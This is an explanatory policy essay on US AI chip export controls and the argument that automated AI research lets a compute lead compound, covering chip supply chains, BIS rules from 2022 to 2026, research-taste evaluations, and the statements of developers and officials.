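# The argument that US chip export controls protect a compounding lead in AI

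## Background: chips, export controls and AI that does AI research

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Developers use these chips to train and run systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls, which now also cover the machines that make the chips, the memory used alongside them and the rental of chips in data centres abroad. The older argument for the controls is that China's armed forces should not have the best American hardware.

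Since 2024, a newer defence of export controls has spread among some AI developers, think tanks and US officials. It starts from the fact that AI systems have begun to do part of AI research. If better AI finds methods that produce still better AI, the country with more computing power may gain a compounding lead, in which being ahead helps it get further ahead. An advantage in chips today could then matter far more than its size suggests.

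### What developers use computing power for

"Compute" means processing capacity, and AI developers use it for three things. Training repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model predicts text or solves problems well. Serving users, or inference, means running the finished model each time someone sends it a question. Research experiments come before a big training run. A team trains a small model to see whether an idea works, generates artificial data, changes one setting and tries again.

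OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than the final training runs for the models they released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million budget and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million budget. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations performed is probably smaller than their share of spending.

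Serving users is the other large use of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on serving users that year. If OpenAI's 2024 proportions still held in 2025, roughly 45% of its compute went to experiments and other exploratory work, and about 5% to final training runs.

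A successful experiment yields a method that can make every later model cheaper or better, while a training run yields one model. A country short of chips can still produce a good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment: a firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot try many new ones. Chip limits therefore affect any single Chinese model less than they affect how many ideas Chinese developers can test and how many users they can serve.

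### What makes an AI chip strong, and who can make one

Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used American chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but developers don't reach that speed in practice. For the similar H800, Denain and Wu assumed that developers achieve between 15% and 35% of the peak during ordinary training. Much of the remaining capacity goes unused while the processor waits for data.

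How long a processor waits for data depends on its memory and the speed of its links to other chips. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted close beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The links matter because developers spread a large model over thousands of processors that must keep exchanging results. Nvidia made the H800 by modifying an existing design to comply with the 2022 controls. It matches the H100's peak speed but moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu lowered their estimate of its useful output. A rule based only on peak speed would miss this difference. RAND still credits the H800 and a sister chip with enabling the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models startled Washington in early 2025.

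A developer can also make up for weak chips by using more of them. RAND roughly estimated in 2025 that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which would use more electricity and make the work harder to divide. At the time, China had no equal to the Nvidia networking equipment and software used to run chips together in such clusters.

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them in factories that few others can rival. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, and the best of these, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and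 the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory that has only deep ultraviolet machines can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. ASML also leads in immersion machines, far ahead of Nikon of Japan. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The United States has leverage because nobody could quickly replace any of these companies, and nearly all of them are in the US or in places that depend on it for their security. The US also claims legal authority over some foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, so a Taiwanese factory or a Korean memory maker may need a US licence to supply a Chinese customer.

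### What export controls can restrict

The simplest control is on finished chips. Exporters must apply for a licence, which the US government can grant or refuse, so the same rules can block almost all sales or allow a steady trade. It has, for example, approved sales to China of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. The persistent weakness is smuggling, because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell through third countries.

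Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly, by limiting how many chips China can make for itself in later years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, considers immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips, and notes that no control on them yet applies to all of China. Tool controls can also cover servicing. Lithography machines need spare parts, software and visits from the maker's engineers, so a government that stops the servicing can reduce the output of machines that a Chinese factory already owns.

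A Chinese designer might instead send its designs to a foreign factory. According to RAND, TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei after a Chinese proxy company placed the order. To guard against this, US rules require the factory to treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as a restricted data-centre chip unless there are grounds to think otherwise.

US regulations list memory separately from processors, so Washington can withhold memory even from a country that can make the processors. RAND reports that word of the December 2024 memory restrictions leaked in July, and that Chinese firms used the intervening months to stockpile several years' supply.

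None of this applies to a developer that rents chips abroad instead of importing them. For years, such remote access was the widest gap in the controls. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips through a cloud service in Thailand. IFP calls Kimi K3 the best current Chinese model. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 tries to close the gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop firms from getting round the limits on physical shipments.

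The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that operate as one. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A Chinese customer below the threshold can do useful research but cannot train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

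### How much AI research AI now does

Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret AI experiments, comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) traces the steps through the company's own history. People wrote all the code until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, then handed whole files to coding agents. They now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last step, which Anthropic has not reached, is a model that designs and develops its own successor.

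Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute reserve "recursive self-improvement" for that last step. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US controls, applies the term to any use of AI to build better AI, and calls it "full" recursive self-improvement when humans no longer intervene. The wider usage is more useful here because most of the argument about chips concerns the stages before that last step. Rhodium Group judges that the full version is not yet possible but may be near. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

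Coding is the most automated part of AI research. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to company figures from June reported by Fortune (2026). But the volume of code is a poor measure of discovery. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises a more direct estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty", to AI help with code. Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can do little to check the estimate. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent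 benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Research depends on taste as much as on writing code. Taste is researchers' term for knowing which problems deserve attention, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, using a method that bears directly on chips.

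Their method separates judgement from programming. The model under test plays a "Researcher", which may only describe experiments and study the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single H100. The eight tasks include selecting training data and hardening a model against hostile prompts, and each run may use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding model. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline. The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach some result and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier on that run is 2. Better taste, measured this way, has the same effect as having more chips, at least for experiments that run one after another.

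Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 times the baseline. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn report several limits to this result. Final scores, as distinct from the compute needed to reach an expert's score, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. So the recent jump is in how quickly models reach an expert's score, and much less in how far they exceed it. The tasks are also small and have a fast, clean measure of success. When the experimenters hid that measure on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified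 contained a component new to the literature, but the human experts invented nothing either, perhaps because forty hours on one chip is too little for invention.

TasteVal does not test how well models choose which problems to work on. There is less evidence about this skill, and the models look weaker at it. Anthropic built a separate test, called TASTE, of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model must pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the answer key about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original comparison, scored 60% at its highest effort, compared with 50% for random guessing.

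In late 2026, AI does most of the coding at one leading developer and chooses experiments on small problems at least as efficiently as good human researchers, but people still largely choose the problems. It is much disputed whether this is close to a self-sustaining process or a long way from one, and the value of the chip controls may depend on the answer. A compute advantage would have some value either way. RAND's 2025 argument was chiefly about deployment. A country with ten times the compute can put ten times as many AI workers into drug discovery, logistics or robotics, and AI research was one use among several. The newer argument puts AI research first. For Rhodium Group, the fundamental question is whether full recursive self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect only gradually. The policy question is whether export controls matter mainly because a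 lead in AI would compound.

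## The argument stated premise by premise

### The first statements

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, was among the first to argue that advances in AI research could speed up further advances, and that this could decide the contest with China. He released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, on 4 June 2024, as Lawfare reported.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, one of the essays, Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods were making a given amount of compute go about three times further each year. He expected AI systems to be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher within a few years. A leading company could then run perhaps 100 million of them and fit a decade of progress into a year, which would make its chips go about 100,000 times further. He thought the most important obstacle was the supply of compute for experiments,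 since a million times more researchers will not make a million times more discoveries if they all have to wait for the same chips. But he found it hard to believe that they couldn't use the chips at least ten times better than people do, by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative tests, and his tenfold speed-up rests on that guess.

At such a speed, a lead of a short time becomes a large lead in capability. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of months could be decisive, because months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI well beyond it. He compared a lead of one to three years to the advantage the US-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31.

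Yet he put little weight on chip controls, and this early version of the compounding argument was more a case for guarding secrets than for withholding chips. He called the controls "incredibly prescient" but explained why they might not hold China back. Chinese factories could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the one used for Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters before chips did, and China builds power plants faster than the United States. He worried most about theft. He thought American methods might soon be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and he expected China to steal them unless American developers radically improved their security.

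Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made chips central to the argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%, and many people had concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, while AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which he expected in 2026 or 2027, would take millions. He argued that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. Well-enforced controls would therefore determine whether both the United States and China have such AI (a bipolar world) or only the United States and its allies do (a unipolar one).

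Only one sentence of Amodei's essay concerns compounding, and it is hedged. He wrote that it was "unclear" whether a unipolar world would last, but that, because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The rest of his argument doesn't depend on compounding. He thought that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could put more talent and money into its military uses and, with its industrial base, pull ahead in everything.

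Egan (2025) describes the loop as a "self-reinforcing cycle" in *Global Compute and National Security*, a July 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Developers can use their newest models before anyone else to run experiments and improve the training of the next generation. More compute allows more and longer experiments, and more artificial training data. She also says the compute needed to reach any given level of ability halves about every eight months, which works against the cycle because each ability soon spreads. In her view, followers can reach last year's frontier with much less compute, while the country with the most compute keeps moving the frontier on. She expects the gap with China to widen if technical trends hold and the controls constrain China more. But much of her report urges Washington to supply chips to friendly countries,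 because relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains.

*2028*, published by Amodei's company, Anthropic, in May 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. It answers the objection that a shortage of chips will teach Chinese developers to be more efficient. Better methods, it argues, are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because finding them takes experiments and using them takes chips. It adds that this feedback between compute and methods strengthens as models do more of the research, so "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead.

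Anthropic then describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls and curbed distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States has failed to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gains more from its slightly weaker models than the United States does from its own, because China puts them to use faster.

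The wording became firmer between 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, Amodei still wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* of a "risk" of a "runaway advantage" and said that the leader "may" be able to increase its lead, but he now said the United States should "absolutely not" sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. By May, the company stated the compounding as a fact, in the present tense, and was cautious only about the size of the lead, which it said it "may be possible" to lock in. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation was the main reason progress had sped up since the summer.

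Some of this new confidence has a basis. In early 2025 automated research was mostly a forecast, and by late 2026 models were writing most of Anthropic's code and choosing small experiments well. But in 2025 Amodei doubted whether a lead would last, and a model's coding skill is little evidence about that. There was no more evidence in May 2026 than in January 2025 that a lead would be "durable".

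### The six premises

None of these works lists its premises. Taken together, the case that export controls protect a compounding lead needs six:

1. Controls make the compute gap between American and Chinese developers wider than it would otherwise be.
2. Automated AI research turns more compute into faster progress, and each advance speeds up the next.
3. Chinese developers cannot soon copy the resulting lead away.
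4. A lead in AI models becomes national power.
5. The United States and its allies would use that power well.
6. The costs of the controls, including faster Chinese self-reliance, are smaller than the gain.

The first premise compares the world with controls to a world without them, so the size of today's gap can't prove it. Anthropic credits the American lead in compute to both the inventiveness of American and allied companies and the controls, and adds that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to buy as many chips. Some of the gap would therefore exist without controls. In 2025 Amodei made the stronger claim that controls were "the only thing" that could stop China from getting millions of chips. Aschenbrenner, who thought 7-nanometre chips were good enough, would have disagreed.

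The second premise contains two claims. The first is that a developer with more chips can test more ideas, which is true whether people or machines choose the ideas. The second is that a developer with better AI has better automated researchers, which is what would make a lead grow by itself. It is less obvious that automated researchers favour the developer with more chips. If they can get ten times as much from each chip, as Aschenbrenner guessed, they would greatly help a developer that is short of chips, provided it had access to such researchers.

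The third premise concerns that proviso. Suppose American developers have ten units of compute to China's one, and one of them finds a method that doubles what a unit can do. If the method stays secret, the effective ratio becomes 20 to 1. If it leaks, China's unit also counts for two, and the ratio returns to 10 to 1. Copying therefore removes the part of the lead that comes from research, but not the part that comes from hardware. Aschenbrenner thought that someone could pass on the essentials of a new method "in a one-hour call".

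Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, despite their shortage of chips, through smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation. It adds that they use American models as tools in their own research. Of these leaks, the last may damage the compounding argument most, because a Chinese team with access to the best American model has the automated researcher. Chip controls can't prevent that access, though they limit how many experiments the team can run. Anthropic therefore asks for restrictions on access to models as well as to chips.

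Supporters defend the fourth premise mainly by analogy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a "virtual country of 100 million geniuses", with 10 million each working on weapons, drone production and intelligence. He writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that the claim is asserted more than shown. He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics should stop mattering.

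The analogies involve much longer leads than anyone expects the controls to produce. Coalition forces in the Gulf War were decades ahead, and the Marines would be centuries ahead, whereas Anthropic hopes for a lead of one or two years. The comparison works only if AI produces decades of military progress in those years, as Aschenbrenner expected. The fourth premise therefore depends on the second, because if AI speeds up research only modestly, a year's lead in models is worth about a year of military progress. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services.

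The fifth premise is partly a judgement about governments. Anthropic holds that elected governments should be responsible for setting AI's rules. Amodei is less comfortable with this than his policy position suggests. His list of actors who might use AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, and AI companies further down. He compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system that could turn on the body, and wants firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Using power well also requires staying in control of the AI that provides it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control a system strong enough to overcome every other source of power. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both reply that a lead gives more time for safety work.

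The sixth premise is about timing. In early 2025 the interviewer from ChinaTalk, a publication that covers China and technology, put to Amodei Nvidia's argument that withholding chips creates customers for Huawei. He conceded that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that span "almost irrelevant", because the years that mattered would be 2026 to 2030. On this reasoning the controls can be worthwhile even if they speed up the growth of a rival chip industry, as long as their benefit comes before that industry catches up. If automated research does not become decisive until 2040, China could have its own chips by then, and the same reasoning would count against the controls. Anthropic also disputes that the controls have this drawback. It points out that Beijing's big semiconductor programmes began years before the controls, and it sees little evidence that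 Chinese production will challenge the American and allied lead.

Because the premises form a chain, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance, assuming that those before it held, would give the whole chain about 26% (0.8⁶). This doesn't refute the argument, since the premises are matters of degree and a government might reasonably accept modest drawbacks for a one-in-four chance of avoiding something terrible. But strong evidence for one premise, such as the recent progress in automated research, isn't enough by itself to establish the conclusion.

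### Other reasons for controls, and a hard case

People who support chip controls often give several reasons at once, as Anthropic's paper does. Four of the reasons people give are distinct from the compounding argument, and they lead to different recommendations. Suppose a Chinese company with no known military customers applies to buy 100,000 previous-generation American chips to develop AI models.

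Officials who want to keep chips from China's armed forces would first check who the buyer is. They might refuse even a civilian company, because the military can end up using its models. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. An official concerned with human rights would ask whether the company serves the police or the censors. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition with biometric records and monitoring of communications, and the worry is that better AI will make such repression cheap enough to apply everywhere. For this concern, chips that run models matter as much as chips that train them.

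A third policy is to stay a fixed number of chip generations ahead. This could allow the sale, since the chips are already out of date. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), a news summary from January, the Trump administration was reportedly considering roughly this policy for exports. But the compounding argument is about total compute, and enough older chips can provide a great deal of it. Someone who fears a compounding lead would object to the sale mainly because the company would use the chips for AI research.

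Trade negotiators would ask what Beijing was offering in return, because controls are useful in bargaining only if Washington is willing to relax them. Amodei rejects treating AI as an instrument of trade policy and compares its importance to that of nuclear weapons. Anthropic does list trade among the issues where an AI lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing, but that leverage comes from keeping the lead. A negotiator would give up part of the lead by relaxing the controls.

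Several reasons for the export controls would hold even if AI research could never be automated. Models might still write code and answer customers, but people would always have to decide what to try and what the results meant. Keeping chips from China's military would make as much sense as before, since drone swarms and cyberattacks don't depend on AI that improves itself. The human rights case would also survive, because the surveillance in Xinjiang didn't need automated researchers. Staying some generations ahead would still preserve an ordinary technological edge, and chips would remain useful in bargaining for as long as China wanted them.

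Without recursive self-improvement, the argument would reduce to the claim that more compute is better than less. American developers could still test more ideas and serve more users, and Amodei's fear of a China with equal AI and a larger industrial base would stand. But the lead would no longer compound, and there would be less reason to think that a few years around 2028 would permanently decide the outcome. China's apparent strategy would also look sound. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes it as accepting models one or two years behind America's while building them faster into robots, drones and missile targeting. That gap is almost exactly the lead that Anthropic hopes to lock in. The essay suggests that Chinese leaders can be so relaxed about it only because they don't really believe in recursive self-improvement.

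## How far US officials have relied on the argument

Since 2022, US officials have mostly justified the chip controls by citing China's weapons programmes, its surveillance of its own people, smuggling, and the general value of American leadership in technology. The reasons BIS has published for its main chip rules don't include a compounding lead. A few officials have come closer to the idea in speeches and interviews, though one of them brought it up to reject it.

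An official makes the compounding claim explicitly by saying that a lead in AI helps a country get further ahead, or implicitly by treating a lead as permanent or decisive without explaining why. An official does not make the claim if their reasons would apply equally to a technology that could not help improve itself.

### The Biden administration, 2022 to 2025

The goal of having the largest possible lead predates the compounding argument. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, set it out in a speech on 16 September 2022, before ChatGPT was released (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough, and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

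Sullivan wanted a large lead because he thought a few technologies matter much more than the rest. He imagined 80% of the country's success depending on 20% of technologies, and he included computing and AI in the 20% because better hardware, algorithms and data were producing discoveries in almost every science and helping to modernise armed forces. He did not make the compounding claim that AI speeds up AI research, although anyone who accepts that claim would want the same large lead.

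BIS issued the first of the current chip rules three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, and recounted its reasons in a later rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It had concluded that foreign military and intelligence services would use advanced AI to plan and decide faster, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It had also concluded that China could use the chips to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to monitor its citizens. BIS considered even small numbers of chips dangerous when used for these purposes. The compounding argument depends on much larger numbers, since a few million chips might decide a national lead in AI research but a few hundred would hardly affect it.

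A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS changed the technical limits that Nvidia had designed the H800 to satisfy. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance was 4,800 or more, however slow its links to other chips, so the H800, at about 15,800, needed one. BIS also began to require licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, a change that became important in 2026. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls. In explaining these rules, BIS again cited the military and surveillance risks it had named in 2022, and did not mention automated research.

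In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's officials issued the AI diffusion rule, the first chip export rule to deal mainly with large quantities of chips. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It would have given eighteen allies and partners easy terms, kept China's strict treatment unchanged, and set most other countries a quota for 2025 to 2027, which companies could exceed if they accepted security conditions. BIS also added a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

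In this rule, BIS treated American leadership as a reason for controls in itself, writing that national security required the United States to stay ahead in the global AI industry. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that the world's AI run "on American rails". But the claim that the lead would compound was at most implied. BIS focused on training runs. It noted that leading developers planned far larger clusters by the end of the decade, and it made an exception for quantities well below those needed to train the most advanced models. An official worried about a compounding lead would also have worried about experiments, which take more of a developer's budget than final training runs and can use much smaller clusters.

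BIS's published reasons are an imperfect guide to what its officials believed. According to the diffusion rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs BIS to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, while preserving American leadership in technology. Officials drafting a rule therefore have a legal reason to write about weapons and leadership, whatever they think about self-improving AI.

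### Sales to China under Trump

The diffusion rule never took full effect. In May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that the administration had not decided what the replacement would be.

The Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. Feith (2026) lists the changes in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again. In December it approved sales of the much more powerful H200. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, supports tight controls and regards both approvals as mistakes.

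Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended the decision to allow H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that China would get only America's fourth-best chip. He wanted Chinese developers to grow dependent on American technology, and he connected the sales with a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. These are arguments for staying some generations ahead and for using the controls in bargaining. Neither concerns what Chinese developers might discover with the chips. The H20's fast memory makes it good at running finished models, including any model that works as an automated researcher. Its modest peak speed would therefore do little to reassure someone who feared a compounding lead.

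Bargaining also affected the rules about who could buy. BIS had extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a company on its list of restricted buyers. It then suspended the change for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). According to Feith, the administration did so after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

Until the H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse such exports to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders and that a laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The buyer must screen remote users. Shipments of a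 given chip to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

That last condition allows China one H200 for every two in America. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a much weaker standard than Sullivan's. A narrow lead would satisfy it, which would be odd for officials to accept if they expected leads in AI to grow by themselves or disappear. The compounding claim does not appear in the rule, and the rule's logic conflicts with it.

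Yet BIS defended this loosening in almost the same words it had used for the tightening a year earlier. It said the H200 rule, too, was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI and to maintain the country's "technological superiority". Officials have used the language of leadership both to restrict sales and to permit them, so their use of it is weak evidence that they accept the compounding argument.

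Feith told the senators that China had not received any H200s by April 2026. He thought this might be due as much to Beijing as to Washington, because some Chinese officials may have wanted their developers to rely on Huawei, and some buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or getting better chips by other means.

In January 2026, the month of the H200 rule, the House of Representatives moved in the opposite direction, voting 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the rental of chips as well as their shipment. Members of both parties supported the bill, but the vote doesn't show which argument persuaded them. A member could have voted for it out of concern about the Chinese military, or because it makes little sense to forbid selling chips to a customer who can still rent them.

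A second gap had opened by accident. Biden's officials had made the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad part of the diffusion rule, and when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule, Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore apparently began buying servers containing Blackwell chips. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule and still applied. Feith welcomed the statement but wanted a full account of what suppliers had already shipped.

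### The rule of November 2026

BIS had created the remote-access gap itself. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if shipping them to that company would have been illegal.

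The interim final rule published on 19 November 2026 narrows that position but does not abandon it. BIS still controls the hardware, so anyone who knowingly supplies chips to a data centre that serves Chinese-headquartered companies above the rule's compute threshold needs a licence. The requirement also applies if a data centre built for other customers later takes on Chinese ones, or if the American chips are part of a foreign product. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

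According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. No licence is needed for qualifying buyers and users with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments.

BIS also tightened the rules for foreign chip factories and for firms that package and test chips. These companies now have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's advanced chip is not a restricted data-centre chip, and their options depend on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. This should make it harder for a Chinese designer to have its chips made at a leading foreign factory, as Huawei did through a proxy at TSMC.

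BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights that it had never enforced. This is a setback for anyone who fears losing a lead in AI research through leaks, because a foreign developer that obtains a model's weights gains all of that model's ability as an automated researcher, which no shipment of chips can provide.

The BIS announcement refers to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", using the new official name for AI. In late September 2026, the president told federal agencies to adopt the term and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among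 federal agencies*. The wording of the announcement is therefore not evidence that the Commerce Department sees the chips as a route to machines far more capable than people.

BIS justified the rule on the grounds that Chinese companies could get round the limits on shipments by renting chips in a third country. This justification assumes that the original restrictions are worthwhile and is compatible with any of the arguments for them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, went slightly further in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", but did not say that the lead would grow.

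The timing of the rule had a more immediate cause. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder. Morrison Foerster also linked it to worldwide attention to chip smuggling and the prospect of intense questioning by Congress. BIS also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Treasury does not normally write export controls, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, had been making strong claims about the value of an AI lead.

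### Buchanan, Sacks and Bessent

In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, said he expected extremely capable AI within a few years. He thought it fundamental to national security that the United States get there first, and spoke chiefly of what the technology would do for armed forces, intelligence agencies and the economy. Those benefits would make a lead valuable, and perhaps decisive for a time, but they wouldn't make it grow. Sullivan had raised a different concern in October 2024, warning that a competitor with weaker models could gain the advantage by putting them to use faster. Both men thought the country could lose its lead through complacency. Buchanan implied that a lead compounds by attaching so much importance to arriving first, while Sullivan hardly made the claim at all.

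David Sacks, who advised Donald Trump on AI in 2025, described the mechanism more clearly than either of them, but said it wasn't happening. In a post on X in August 2025, he wrote that pessimists had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself and leave every other model far behind. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different developers were better at different things.

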